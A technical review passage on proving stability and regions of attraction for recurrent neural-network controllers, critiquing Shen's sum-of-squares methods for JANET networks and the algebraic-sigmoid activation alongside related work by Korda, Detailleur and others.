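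A different procedure avoids the alternation by splitting the search into two stages. The user first chooses a region $\mathcal{Q}$ and finds a quadratic $V$ that decreases everywhere in it. A second program then finds the largest set $V \le \rho$ that fits inside $\mathcal{Q}$. Detailleur and colleagues describe this as the existing method for feedforward controllers and criticise it for optimising the certified region only indirectly, because the first stage doesn't account for its final size.

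Raising the degree of the Lyapunov functions and multipliers can also enlarge the region of attraction, as Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) found in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*. But it makes the sum-of-squares programs larger, and their size seriously limits the whole approach.

### Two examples with ten cells

Shen tested Method I on two systems, each with a network of ten JANET cells. In both, $V$ and all the multipliers were quadratic, so the certified region was an ellipsoid.

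The network in one test was a model of the plant rather than a controller. The plant was the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator,

$$\dot x_1 = -x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - x_2 + x_1^2 x_2,$$

a standard benchmark because its exact region of attraction is known. Only $x_2$ was measured. Shen sampled 10,000 starting states from a 6-by-6 square around the origin, simulated each for 12 seconds and discarded the runs that diverged. Each remaining run gave 100 measurements, one every 0.12 seconds. From the first 10, a trained linear map with an offset computed the network's initial memory, and the network then had to predict the other 90. Some of the measured curves cross, so a single measurement doesn't determine what comes next.

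The certificate was an ellipsoid in the ten-dimensional space of memory contents, so it couldn't be compared directly with a region in the plane. Shen sampled many starting states of the oscillator, simulated ten steps from each, computed the corresponding initial memory and checked whether it was inside the ellipsoid. The starting states that passed covered much of the true region of attraction.

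This shows that the method can certify a useful region for a network with gates, but it doesn't prove anything about the oscillator. If the memory is inside the ellipsoid, the network's prediction is guaranteed to tend to zero, though the network only approximates the plant. The approximation is especially suspect near the boundary, because the training data contained no diverging runs.

The double integrator is closer to this report's subject because the network controls the plant. The command was a linear combination of the ten cells. The memory always started at zero, so Shen plotted the slice of the ellipsoid with zero memory and compared it with the starting states from which simulations converged. The two regions agreed closely. The slice also extended well beyond the 6-by-6 square used for training. For example, the certificate covers a mass starting at position 10 with velocity 1,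 even though training may not have included that state.

The text describes the ellipsoid as six-dimensional, but it should have twelve dimensions, two for the plant states and ten for the memory cells. More seriously, the constraints printed in the thesis are too weak to prove that this loop converges.

### A dead zone within the constraints

Consider an activation that ignores small inputs:

$$
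\varphi(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |a| \le 0.25,\\ \operatorname{sign}(a)\,\min\big(|a| - 0.25,\ 0.77\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

The dead-zone function's output is zero for inputs from 0 to 0.25, then rises with slope 1 until it reaches 0.77, and stays there. The function is odd and satisfies all four of Shen's static constraints. At an input of 0.2, for instance, the sector condition gives $(0 - 0.2)\cdot 0 = 0$, and the shifted sectors give $(-0.77)(0.05)$ and $(0.77)(-0.45)$, both negative. At an input of 0.75, the output is 0.50, the lowest that the constraints allow.

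Suppose $\varphi$ replaces every $\tanh$ in the double-integrator loop, and the mass starts at rest at a nonzero distance from the target, with zero memory. If the distance is small enough, every gate's input is below 0.25, so all the gate outputs are zero. JANET's update then reduces to $c^+ = \tfrac12 c$, which keeps the memory at zero. The command is also zero, so the mass never moves.

No convergence certificate can be built from these constraints, because it would apply to $\varphi$ as well as to $\tanh$, and the loop with $\varphi$ does not converge. Weakening the claim from "$V$ decreases" to "$V$ never increases" doesn't help. If the mass starts exactly at the target with a tiny velocity, it drifts at that velocity until it reaches the edge of the dead zone. We can make the initial value of $V$ as close to zero as we like by choosing a smaller starting velocity, but $V$ at the edge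 is always above some fixed positive number, so $V$ must increase somewhere on the way.

Polynomials of higher degree can't remove this obstacle, because the dead-zone loop is a counterexample that satisfies the constraints. Shen's integral constraint can't either, because the bound on $z\tanh z$ relies only on the sector condition, which $\varphi$ also satisfies. Even the slope constraint from Yin and colleagues would allow the dead zone if it required only slopes between 0 and 1.

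Other values of $\beta$ change the width of the dead zone, which extends to $\operatorname{artanh}\beta - \beta$ on either side of zero. Shen found similarly tight bounds for values from 0.65 to 0.8, which give half-widths from 0.13 to 0.30. A pair of shifted sectors with $\beta = 0.3$ would reduce the half-width to about 0.01. But any finite number of such pairs leaves a dead zone where the mass can still stop.

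The published ellipse must therefore depend on something beyond the printed constraints, such as tighter bounds in the code or a solver tolerance loose enough to allow a slightly invalid solution. The simulations suggest that the controller works in that region, but they do not prove it.

La Bella and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for recurrent networks without products between gates. Their certificate uses only the global sector condition and a quadratic $V$. It can exist only if the loop can be shown stable with the same $V$ both when every activation is replaced by zero and when every activation is replaced by the identity, because both replacements lie in the sector.

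With zero gate outputs, the double integrator's loop matrix has two eigenvalues equal to 1 and ten equal to $\tfrac12$, so it isn't stable. The Van der Pol network has no plant attached, and its memory halves at every step when the gate outputs are zero, so the dead-zone argument does not rule out a certificate for it.

### A sector that excludes the dead zone

$\tanh$ satisfies a stronger condition when its inputs are bounded. Yin and colleagues use the fact that for inputs between $-\bar v$ and $\bar v$, the graph of $\tanh$ lies between two lines through the origin, with slopes $\tanh(\bar v)/\bar v$ and 1. The lower slope is 0.76 for $\bar v = 1$ and 0.33 for $\bar v = 3$. Because it is positive, this local sector excludes every function that outputs zero for a nonzero input in that range.

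The proof must then show that the inputs stay in the chosen range. If $V = x^\top P x$ and the certified region is $V \le 1$, the largest value that a linear expression $w^\top x$ takes in the region is $\sqrt{w^\top P^{-1} w}$. Requiring this to be at most $\bar v$ is another LMI, so the solver can handle both conditions together. The proof then works by induction. If a state is in the region, its inputs are in the range, so the local sector applies at that step and $V$ decreases, which keeps the next state in the region. The inputs to JANET's gates are linear in the closed-loop state, so the same test could be added to Shen's program.

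Yin and colleagues note a trade-off in the choice of $\bar v$. A wider range leaves room for a larger certified region but loosens the sectors. They suggest trying a grid of values and keeping the one that gives the largest region.

One of their examples is a pendulum with a motor limited to 0.7 newton-metres. The controller is a feedforward network with two layers of 32 $\tanh$ units that receives the angle and angular velocity. They restricted the inputs to the first layer's $\tanh$ units to between −0.1 and 0.1, where the lower slope is 0.997, so that layer is almost linear in the certified region. They also bounded the pendulum's own nonlinearity within a narrow sector, since $\theta - \sin\theta$ lies between 0 and $0.087\,\theta$ for angles up to 0.73 radians in either direction.

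### Why the certificate covers only a region

For some plants, no improvement in the bounds can produce a global certificate. Take $x^+ = 2x + u$ with commands limited to $|u| \le 1$. If $x$ is at least 1, then

$$x^+ - 1 \;\ge\; 2x - 1 - 1 \;=\; 2\,(x - 1).$$

If the state starts above 1, its distance from 1 at least doubles at every step, whatever the controller does. A state that starts exactly at 1 can at best stay there. The same holds on the negative side, so no controller can bring the state back unless it starts strictly between −1 and 1. This is also true of controllers with memory, because the argument uses only the limit on the command.

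An LSTM or JANET controller with a linear output layer has such a limit too. With a hidden state between −1 and 1, the command can't exceed the sum of the absolute output weights plus any constant offset.

The controller $u = -\tanh(2x)$ shows how to find the region using local sectors. The state evolves by $x^+ = 2x - \tanh(2x)$. If the local sector has lower slope $\sigma$, then $\tanh(2x)$ lies between $2\sigma x$ and $2x$, so $x^+$ lies between 0 and $2(1-\sigma)x$. The state is therefore certain to shrink if $\sigma > \tfrac12$.

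| Certified starting range | Lower slope $\sigma$ | Largest possible ratio of $\lvert x^+\rvert$ to $\lvert x\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 | 0.924 | 0.15 |
| ±0.50 | 0.762 | 0.48 |
| ±0.75 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| ±0.95 | 0.503 | 0.99 |

The slope reaches $\tfrac12$ at $x \approx 0.957$, where $\tanh(2x) = x$ and the state stays constant. Beyond this point, the state moves away from zero. In this example, the local sectors certify every starting state from which the loop converges, while the global sector certifies none because it allows an output of zero, which would double the state at every step. The four static constraints also allow an output of zero when $|2x|$ is below 0.25, so they fail there too.

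Local sectors also set the limit in an example from *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025). The bounds on a trained network widen as the measurement grows, and they reach the critical slope when the measurement is 12.2.

A controller with bounded commands can still stabilise some plants globally, meaning from every starting state. Sussmann, Sontag and Yang (1994) proved this for linear plants in continuous time in *A general result on the stabilization of linear systems using bounded controls*, under two conditions. The commands must be able to influence every part of the plant that isn't already stable by itself, and no eigenvalue of the uncontrolled plant may have a positive real part. One of their constructions has the form of a network with one hidden layer.

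In discrete time, the corresponding condition is that no eigenvalue has modulus above 1. The plant $x^+ = 2x + u$ violates this, but the double integrator just satisfies it because both its eigenvalues equal 1. Some bounded controller can therefore bring the mass to rest from any position and velocity, but a network trained on a 6-by-6 square might not.

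## Choosing an activation that can be described exactly

The dead zone appears in the proof because $\tanh$ satisfies no polynomial equation, so polynomial constraints can only approximate it. In *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, Korda (2022) excludes $\tanh$ for this reason and certifies only networks with activations that polynomial constraints can describe exactly.

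An engineer who trains the controller can choose its activation, though. Other functions are smooth, increasing and bounded like $\tanh$, and Shen's Method II uses one that, unlike $\tanh$, satisfies a polynomial equation. Method II changes the network so that its gates need no bounds, instead of adding constraints to tighten the bounds on a given network as Method I does.

### The algebraic sigmoid

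The replacement is the algebraic sigmoid,

$$\tau = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1+z^2}},$$

which audio engineers already use to limit signals smoothly. A pair $(z, \tau)$ lies on its graph exactly when

$$\tau^2(1+z^2) = z^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau z \ge 0.$$

If a pair is on the graph, squaring the definition gives the equation, and the inequality holds because $\tau$ has the same sign as $z$. Conversely, the equation implies $\tau = \pm z/\sqrt{1+z^2}$. If $z \ne 0$, the minus sign would make $\tau z$ negative, so the inequality rules it out. If $z = 0$, both signs give $\tau = 0$.

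For example, $z = 0.75$ gives $\sqrt{1+z^2} = 1.25$ and $\tau = 0.6$. Both sides of the equation then equal $0.5625$. The value $\tau = -0.6$ also satisfies the equation, but it makes $\tau z$ negative ($-0.45$).

The exact description also fixes the slope at the origin. For any $z \neq 0$, dividing the equation by $z^2(1+z^2)$ gives

$$\left(\frac{\tau}{z}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{1+z^2},$$

so $\tau/z$ must approach 1 as $z$ approaches zero. At $z = 0.2$, the constraints of Method I allow any output from 0 to 0.2, while the equation and the inequality allow only 0.196. The dead-zone function fails immediately, because an output of zero at $z = 0.2$ would require $0 = 0.04$. Local sectors on $\tanh$ also exclude the dead zone, but they still allow a range of slopes, such as 0.76 to 1.

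With the slope fixed, the loop near its target is a single linear system instead of a family of possible ones. In JANET's update, the forget gate appears only in the products $c \odot \tau_f$ and $\tau_f \odot \tau_c$. Shen's gates have no constant offsets, so both products are negligible close to zero and the update reduces to $c^+ \approx \tfrac12(c + z_c)$, where $z_c$ is the input to the candidate. If the resulting linear system is stable, some quadratic $V$ decreases near the target.

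The algebraic sigmoid differs from $\tanh$ mainly in how slowly it saturates.

| Input | Algebraic sigmoid | $\tanh$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.196 | 0.197 |
| 0.75 | 0.600 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 0.995 |

The algebraic sigmoid's slow saturation matters for long memories. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby initialised JANET for long sequences and obtained a forget value of 0.9987, which requires $\tau_f = 0.9974$. A $\tanh$ gate reaches that at an input of 3.3, but the algebraic sigmoid needs 13.8. If we swap the activation and leave the input at 3.3, the forget value falls to 0.979, and after twenty steps the cell keeps 65% of its content instead of 97%. Training can compensate with larger weights. Slow saturation also helps training, because at an input of 3 the algebraic sigmoid's slope is 0.032, about three times that of $\tanh$.

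### Checking only where $V$ stays constant

The programs in the previous section check that $V$ decreases over the whole candidate region. Method II checks only the states where $V$ does not change.

Suppose that $V$ decreases close to the target, and that no nonzero state with $V(s) < \rho$ satisfies $V(s^+) = V(s)$. Then $V$ decreases throughout the region $V(s) < \rho$. If it increased at some state there, we could draw a path inside the region from that state to a point near the target. The change in $V$ would be positive at the start of the path and negative at the end, so it would be zero somewhere in between, which we have ruled out.

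The argument assumes that the loop is continuous and that the region is in one piece. A quadratic $V$ always satisfies the second assumption because its region is an ellipsoid. With a more complicated $V$, the region could have several pieces, and a discrete-time trajectory could jump from one to another. Shen mentions connected pieces for continuous time but leaves the condition out of the discrete-time version.

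The loop $x^+ = 2x - \tanh(2x)$ from the previous section becomes easy to analyze with the new activation:

$$x^+ = 2x - \tau, \qquad \tau^2(1+4x^2) = 4x^2, \qquad \tau x \ge 0.$$

With $V = x^2$, $V$ stays constant when $x^+ = x$ or $x^+ = -x$, that is, when $\tau = x$ or $\tau = 3x$. Substituting $\tau = x$ into the equation gives $x = 0$ or $x^2 = \tfrac34$. Substituting $\tau = 3x$ gives $x = 0$ or $9 + 36x^2 = 4$, which has no real solution. So $V$ stays constant only at $0$ and at $x = \pm 0.866$, where $V = 0.75$. Near zero the state shrinks very quickly, because the slopes of $2x$ and $\tau$ cancel. Every state that starts strictly between $-0.866$ and $0.866$ therefore converges to zero. This interval is the entire region of attraction, since a state that starts at $0.866$ never moves.

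### Sums of squares on a variety

In higher dimensions, we can't list the states where $V$ stays constant, but if the loop is polynomial, they are the solutions of the polynomial equation $V(s^+) - V(s) = 0$. The set of solutions to a system of polynomial equations is called a variety. We write this one as $\mathcal{V}$ and want the largest $\rho$ such that $V(s) \ge \rho$ at every point of $\mathcal{V}$ except the origin.

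The origin needs special treatment because it always belongs to $\mathcal{V}$ and has $V = 0$. If we required $V - \rho \ge 0$ there, $\rho$ could not be positive. Shen therefore multiplies by the squared length of $s$, which is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, and looks for the largest $\rho$ such that

$$s^\top s\,\big(V(s) - \rho\big)\ \text{ is a sum of squares on } \mathcal{V}.$$

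"On $\mathcal{V}$" means that the polynomial must equal a sum of squares at every point of $\mathcal{V}$ but may differ from it elsewhere. In the one-dimensional example, the condition is $x^2(x^2 - \rho) \ge 0$ at three points, which holds for every $\rho$ up to 0.75.

A more common approach is to add a multiple of the equation and require the result to be a sum of squares everywhere. This can fail when the multiplier's degree is too low. Shen illustrates it with the statement that $x + 1 = 0$ implies $x^2 - 1 \le 0$. To prove this with a multiplier, we need a $\lambda(x)$ such that

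$$x^2 - 1 + \lambda(x)\,(x+1) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x.$$

No constant $\lambda$ works, because $x^2$ eventually dominates. The linear multiplier $\lambda = 1 - x$ works because it makes the left-hand side zero. The variety contains only the point $x = -1$, where we compute $1 - 1 = 0$. Working on the variety avoids choosing a multiplier for the equation and leads to a smaller program.

The engineer has to choose $V$ beforehand because $V$ appears in the definition of $\mathcal{V}$. The unknown $\rho$ then enters the condition linearly, so one convex program can find the largest $\rho$. In Method I, the search could improve $V$ but had to alternate between programs. The linearised loop is again a natural source for $V$, and the linearisation is correct because the slope of the gates is exact.

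### Why finitely many random points are enough

Exact algebra on a variety normally requires a Gröbner basis, a special set of polynomials that generates all the consequences of the defining equations. Computing one can be very hard when there are many variables. Shen instead draws random points $s_k$ on the variety and imposes the condition only there:

$$s_k^\top s_k\,\big(V(s_k) - \rho\big) = n(s_k)^\top Q\, n(s_k), \qquad Q \succeq 0.$$

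Here $n$ is a vector of monomials and $Q$ is the positive semidefinite matrix that the solver looks for. At each sample, the monomials are numbers, so the condition is a linear equation in $\rho$ and the entries of $Q$.

The samples test whether two polynomials of bounded degree are equal, and a finite number of values can settle that for the whole variety. By contrast, testing a controller at a thousand random points and finding $V \ge \rho$ at each would prove nothing about the points in between.

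For example, a polynomial of degree 2 in two variables has six coefficients, for $1$, $x$, $y$, $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$, but on the unit circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, so only five of these monomials are independent. If two such polynomials agree at five distinct points of the circle, they agree on all of it, because their difference has degree at most 2 and so has at most four zeros on the circle unless it is zero everywhere there. If one of them is a sum of squares, the other is then non-negative on the whole circle.

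On most varieties, an unlucky choice of samples can fail to determine a polynomial. Six points in the plane determine a polynomial of degree 2 unless all six lie on a single conic, such as an ellipse or a parabola. Samples that avoid all such coincidences are called generic, and random samples are generic with probability one once there are enough of them. To test whether the samples suffice, we evaluate the relevant monomials at each sample and stack the results as rows of a matrix. When further samples no longer raise the matrix's rank, they add no information. For polynomials of degree 2 on the circle, the rank stops at five.

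Producing the samples means solving the polynomial equations numerically, which gets harder as the number of equations grows. For a network with algebraic sigmoids, though, a formula gives the gate outputs at any state, so the solver only needs to follow a random ray out from the target until $V(s^+) = V(s)$. This is a one-variable root search, and different processors can search different rays in parallel.

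### The program for a JANET controller

A network with $n_c$ cells has $2n_c$ gate outputs $\tau_i$, each with an input $z_i$ that is linear in the closed-loop state when the measurements are linear. As in Method I, the next state $s^+$ is a polynomial in $s$ and these outputs if the plant is polynomial. Method II then maximises $\rho$ subject to

$$s^\top s\,\big(V(s) - \rho\big) - \sum_{i=1}^{2n_c} l_i(s,\tau)\,\tau_i z_i \ \text{ being a sum of squares on } \mathcal{V},$$

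$$\mathcal{V} = \big\{(s,\tau) : V(s^+) = V(s),\ \ \tau_i^2(1+z_i^2) = z_i^2 \text{ for every } i\big\},$$

where each multiplier $l_i$ is itself a sum of squares. The multipliers handle the sign conditions. Without them, a network with ten cells would have 20 gates whose outputs could each be positive or negative, and the proof would have to cover up to $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations at a single state when only one is real.

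The program printed in Shen's thesis differs from this one in two important ways. It has a plus sign in front of the sum, and its definition of $\mathcal{V}$ leaves out the equation $V(s^+) = V(s)$.

The S-procedure requires the minus sign. At true gate outputs, every $l_i\tau_i z_i$ is non-negative. If the expression with the minus sign is non-negative, then $s^\top s\,(V - \rho)$ is at least as large as the sum and therefore non-negative as well. With a plus sign, large multipliers can hide a negative value. In the one-dimensional example, take $\rho = 100$ and the constant multiplier $l = 50$. At $x = \pm0.866$, we have $\tau z = 1.5$, and the printed expression equals

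$$0.75\,(0.75 - 100) + 50 \cdot 1.5 = 0.56,$$

which is positive. The program would therefore certify every start with $|x| < 10$, although a state that starts at 1 moves to 1.11 and keeps growing.

Leaving out $V(s^+) = V(s)$ removes the plant and the update rule from the program. If only the sign were corrected to a minus, the condition would require $V \ge \rho$ at every nonzero state, which no positive $\rho$ satisfies. These are probably writing errors, because the thesis states the zero-difference condition correctly just before the program and its background chapter gives the S-procedure with a minus. But a reader who implements the program as printed would get meaningless certificates.

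### What the new activation does to accuracy

Shen tested the activation on four classification tasks, using networks with one layer of 128 units. The tasks were MNIST (with each digit read one row or column at a time), pMNIST (which shuffles the pixels), IMDB film reviews and MIT-BIH heartbeat recordings. In the "swapped" networks, algebraic sigmoids replaced $\tanh$ after training, with the weights unchanged. The "retrained" networks are the swapped networks after further training. The table gives mean accuracies in percent over ten runs.

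| Network | MNIST | pMNIST | IMDB | MIT-BIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LSTM | 98.9 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 85.4 |
| JANET with $\tanh$ | 98.3 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 87.9 |
| JANET, swapped | 95.3 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 82.1 |
| JANET, retrained | 97.8 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 84.8 |

With the new activation, accuracy on MIT-BIH fell from 87.9% to 84.8% even after retraining, although the thesis says that the activation does not sacrifice network performance. The drop means about a quarter more errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the standard deviations between runs were only 0.10 to 0.29 points. Accuracy also fell by 0.5 points on MNIST and 0.9 points on pMNIST. On IMDB it rose from 93.2% to 94.8%, which means almost a quarter fewer errors.

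The gain on IMDB may not come from the activation, because the retrained networks also had more training than the $\tanh$ networks. Giving the original JANET the same extra training would have separated the two effects. Training a network with algebraic sigmoids from the start would also have been a useful test, since an engineer building a new controller would do the same.

The retrained network's accuracy was within 1.1 points of the standard LSTM's on every task and higher on pMNIST. The activation therefore loses little accuracy on average, though it does lose some. Classification accuracy is also weak evidence of performance in control, where a small loss of precision might not matter at all if the controller becomes provably stable.

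### A satellite with a missing measurement

Shen's example of Method II is a satellite that has to stop rotating and point in a given direction. Its six states are three angular velocities $\omega$ and three parameters $\psi$ for its orientation:

$$H\dot\omega = -\,\omega \times H\omega + u, \qquad \dot\psi = \tfrac12\,(\omega + \psi \times \omega + \psi\psi^\top \omega),$$

where $H$ is a diagonal matrix of moments of inertia, with entries 2, 1 and 1, and the three commands $u$ are torques. These equations are polynomial, as the method requires. The controller, a network with eight cells and algebraic sigmoids, received five of the six states and learned by reinforcement learning, as in the double-integrator example. The closed-loop state has 14 entries, and the loop contains 16 gates.

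For training, Shen advanced the model in time steps of 0.001, so one unit of time takes 1,000 steps. An unrolled proof over those steps would have to cover 16,000 gate evaluations, while Method II compares only one step with the next. The thesis shows two slices of the certified region and starting states that converged in simulation, but it doesn't give the region's size or the $V$ used to certify it.

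A more serious problem with the example as described is that the loop never converges from some states arbitrarily close to the target. The missing measurement is the sixth state, the third orientation parameter. Suppose the satellite is at rest at its target and the network is sending zero torque. If we turn the satellite slightly about its third axis and leave it at rest with the network's memory unchanged, none of the five measurements changes, so the network keeps sending zero torque and the satellite stays where it is. This happens however small the turn is.

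This would be true of any controller with these five measurements, because neither the torques nor the rotation depends on the orientation while the satellite is at rest. $V(s^+)$ equals $V(s)$ at all those states, so a correct Method II program could not return a positive $\rho$. The thesis may name the wrong measurement. If an angular velocity were missing instead, the network could infer it from the changing orientation. As reported, the example shows that Shen could train a controller with algebraic sigmoids and set up the program at this size, but it isn't good evidence that the resulting region is valid.

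### Other activations that polynomials describe

A function is semialgebraic if polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph exactly. The ReLU, $y = \max(0, x)$, is the best-known example among activations:

$$y\,(y - x) = 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \ge 0.$$

The equation restricts the output $y$ to either 0 or $x$, and the inequalities select the larger. Shen's version leaves out $y \ge 0$, so at $x = -1$ it allows both $y = 0$ and $y = -1$. A verifier using it would have to allow for units that pass negative inputs through unchanged. Korda gives all three conditions.

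Shen also mentions $y = x/(1+|x|)$, which Alexandre Megretski suggested, as a candidate for future work. An extra variable $a$ for the absolute value makes its description simple:

$$a^2 = x^2, \qquad a \ge 0, \qquad y\,(1+a) = x.$$

Its slope at the origin is also 1, and its conditions all have degree 2 or less. But it saturates even more slowly than the algebraic sigmoid, reaching only 0.75 at an input of 3.

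The algebraic sigmoid's own equation has degree 4, which an extra variable can also reduce. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, proposed a rescaled version, $cx/\sqrt{1+(cx)^2}$ with $c = 1.171$. This value of $c$ keeps the function within about 0.045 of $\tanh$ at every input, compared with 0.074 for Shen's version, although the slope at the origin becomes 1.171. A few months later, Detailleur and colleagues described the same function using only quadratic conditions. For $c = 1$, their description amounts to

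$$\lambda^2 = 1 + z^2, \qquad \lambda \ge 1, \qquad \lambda\tau = z.$$

At $z = 0.75$ this gives $\lambda = 1.25$ and again $\tau = 0.6$. Because $\lambda$ is positive, $\tau$ must have the same sign as $z$, so the condition $\tau z \ge 0$ is no longer necessary.

Both papers also introduce a smooth version of the ReLU, which replaces the zero in the ReLU's equation, $y(y-x) = 0$, with a positive constant $c$. Setting $c = (\ln 2)^2$ makes it equal at $x = 0$ to softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, the smooth activation it approximates.

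### Lyapunov functions that include the network's outputs

Korda showed how to use exact descriptions to certify a polynomial plant controlled by a feedforward network. The method searches for a polynomial $V$ that is non-negative and falls by at least $\|x\|^2$ at every step. The squared distances from the target then have a finite sum, as in Yin and colleagues' argument, so the state converges. $V$ may depend on the state, the command and the outputs of the hidden units. With ReLUs, $V$ can therefore be a different polynomial of the state in different parts of the state space, even when it is quadratic in its arguments.

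Korda tested the method on linear plants with random ReLU networks, constructed so that many of the loops were stable. The method certified every stable loop and none of the unstable ones. For ten states, the solver took 59 seconds with one layer of 500 neurons and 16 seconds with 30 layers of 20 neurons. Random loops may be easier to certify than loops with trained controllers, so these results are better evidence of the method's speed than of how often it succeeds in practice.

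Certifying a limited region with such a flexible $V$ needs more care. Detailleur and colleagues show the danger using the unstable system $x^+ = 2x$. The function $V = \tfrac15(x^2-4)^2$ is never negative, and

$$V(x) - V(2x) = 4.8\,x^2 - 3x^4,$$

which is more than $x^2$ at every nonzero state with $|x| \le \tfrac12$. So $V$ falls at every step in that range even though the state is moving away from zero. It can do so because its value at zero is a local maximum. One remedy is to build $V$ only from terms that have their minimum at the target. Another is to prove at the same time that the system never leaves the region, in which case any non-negative continuous $V$ with the required decrease must have its minimum at the target.

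Their algorithm uses the second remedy and starts from a small region around the target, which it gets from the linearised loop. It then alternates between enlarging the region with its shape fixed and changing the shape with some of the multipliers fixed. A constraint ensures that each new region contains the previous one. In the test, a ReLU network with two layers of five units imitated a controller that plans ten steps ahead, for the plant

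$$x_1^+ = x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad x_2^+ = 1.05x_2 + 0.1u, \qquad |u| \le 1.$$

Like $x^+ = 2x + u$ in the previous section, this plant is so unstable that no controller with limited commands can stabilise it from every state. The algorithm stopped after seven iterations. The certified region was smaller than the set of states from which the planning controller has a valid plan, but it included some states outside that set.

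The other test used the smooth activations in a controller for a mass on a spring. The controller combined two of the ReLU-like units to keep its command between −1 and 1, and a $V$ of degree 4 proved convergence from every starting state. Neither test's controller has memory.

For controllers with memory, Detailleur and colleagues add the network's memory to the plant's state, as the closed-loop state $s$ does, and treat the rest of the network as a controller without memory. They prove that this works for recurrent equilibrium networks, a class they say includes LSTMs. However, their equations for the class update the memory by a weighted sum of the old memory and the activations' outputs, while an LSTM also multiplies these quantities together. Their proof as written doesn't cover those products, but extending it is straightforward. The programs already accept polynomial plants, so the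 products can go into the plant's equations, with the gate outputs as commands to the plant.

### Exact gates do not make every search succeed

An exact description removes one source of failed proofs, but others remain. Korda proved that no algorithm can decide, for every linear plant with a ReLU controller, whether the loop converges to zero from everywhere and stays close to zero when it starts close. The proof relies on the identity

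$$\operatorname{sat}(x) = \max(0, x+1) - \max(0, x-1) - 1,$$

where $\operatorname{sat}$ limits its input to values between −1 and 1. ReLU networks can therefore reproduce any system of the form $x^+ = \operatorname{sat}(Dx)$, and an earlier theorem had shown that no algorithm can decide the stability of all such systems.

Therefore, no formula can give a high enough polynomial degree in advance. If one could, running the program at that degree would settle every case. A user whose search fails can raise the degree and try again, but may never learn whether the loop is unstable or the polynomials are still too simple. The theorem concerns ReLU networks and convergence from every starting state, so it doesn't directly settle the question for algebraic sigmoids or for a limited region.

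Korda proved that if a loop has a sufficiently smooth Lyapunov function with quadratic bounds, it also has a polynomial one on any closed and bounded set of states. That condition is close to exponential stability, though Korda could not show that exponential stability alone implies it. Even if a polynomial $V$ exists, the sum-of-squares program may not find it, because the program also needs multipliers of a high enough degree.

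### Controllers already trained with $\tanh$

Method II is little use to someone who has a $\tanh$ controller in service and can't retrain it. Swapping the activations without retraining produces a different controller. On Shen's four tasks, this lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 5.8 points, and in a control loop even a small change in the commands could affect stability. Retraining recovers most of the accuracy, but any earlier tests of the controller then have to be repeated. Shen accepts this limit and recommends Method I for networks that must keep their activations.

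Detailleur and colleagues suggest writing $\tanh x$ as the rescaled algebraic sigmoid plus a bounded error $\delta$, and leave a closer study to future work. With $c = 1.171$, the error can reach about ±0.044. If this bound is the only constraint, an input of zero may produce an output of up to 0.044, so the verifier can't assume that the loop stays at rest at its target. Adding the ordinary sector condition fixes this, but a dead zone remains for inputs between about −0.038 and 0.038. It is much narrower than the one in Method I, but it still rules out a proof of convergence for the double integrator.

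An error proportional to the output would avoid the dead zone. For positive $z$, $\tanh z$ is always at least as large as Shen's algebraic sigmoid $a = z/\sqrt{1+z^2}$, because $\sinh z \ge z$, and it is never more than 1.09 times as large. The two functions are odd, so for every input the output $\tau = \tanh z$ satisfies

$$(\tau - a)(\tau - 1.09\,a) \le 0.$$

This is a quadratic constraint on $\tau$ and $a$, and it allows only slopes between 1 and 1.09 at the origin. For the original loop $x^+ = 2x - \tanh(2x)$, it certifies every start within $\pm0.866$, compared with a true region of $\pm0.957$, without changing the network or choosing a range of inputs in advance. In a larger loop, each gate would need an extra variable for $a$, and $V$ would again have to decrease for every function in the band.

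## Training a controller so that its stability can be proved

If the search for a certificate fails after training, the engineer can't tell whether the problem lies in the controller or the search. Gu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the form of the proof first, then restricting the weights throughout training to a set for which that proof works.

Gu and colleagues argue that a reward promotes stability only indirectly. It is summed over runs of limited length, so a controller can score well on every sampled run and still diverge from an untested starting state. Restricting the weights to stabilising ones is hard because those weights don't form a convex set, even when the controller and plant are both linear. Gu and colleagues therefore work with a convex part of that set and choose a new part after every update.

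### A linear loop with activations in feedback

The plant is linear, $x^+ = A_Gx + B_Gu$ with measurement $y = C_Gx$, and its matrices are known. The controller has memory $c$ and computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
c^+ &= A_K c + B_1 w + B_2 y,\\
u &= C_1 c + D_1 w + D_2 y,\\
v &= C_2 c + D_3 y, \qquad w = \tanh v.
\end{aligned}
$$

Every equation here is linear except the last. Without the activations $w$, the controller is an ordinary linear compensator. For example, the double-integrator controller with one remembered number has $A_K = 0$, $B_2 = 1$, $C_1 = 0.4$ and $D_2 = -0.5$.

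Since $\tanh v$ lies between 0 and $v$, its sector is $[0,1]$. A loop transformation centres this sector on zero by writing

$$w = \tfrac12\,(v + z), \qquad z = 2\tanh v - v.$$

The new signal $z$ lies between $-v$ and $v$, so $z^2 \le v^2$ for every unit. The term $\tfrac12 v$ is linear in the memory and the measurement, so it can join the linear part. The whole loop, with $s$ again the closed-loop state, becomes

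$$s^+ = \mathcal{A}s + \mathcal{B}z, \qquad v = \mathcal{C}s.$$

With $V = s^\top P s$, the S-procedure gives the condition

$$V(s^+) - \rho^2 V(s) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^2 - z_i^2) \le 0 \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } z,$$

where every $\lambda_i$ is positive and $\rho$ is a decay rate. The sum is never negative for real activations, so $V$ shrinks by at least a factor of $\rho^2$ per step. If the memory starts at zero, the plant's distance from the target after $k$ steps is at most $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\rho^k$ times its initial value, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of $P$'s largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

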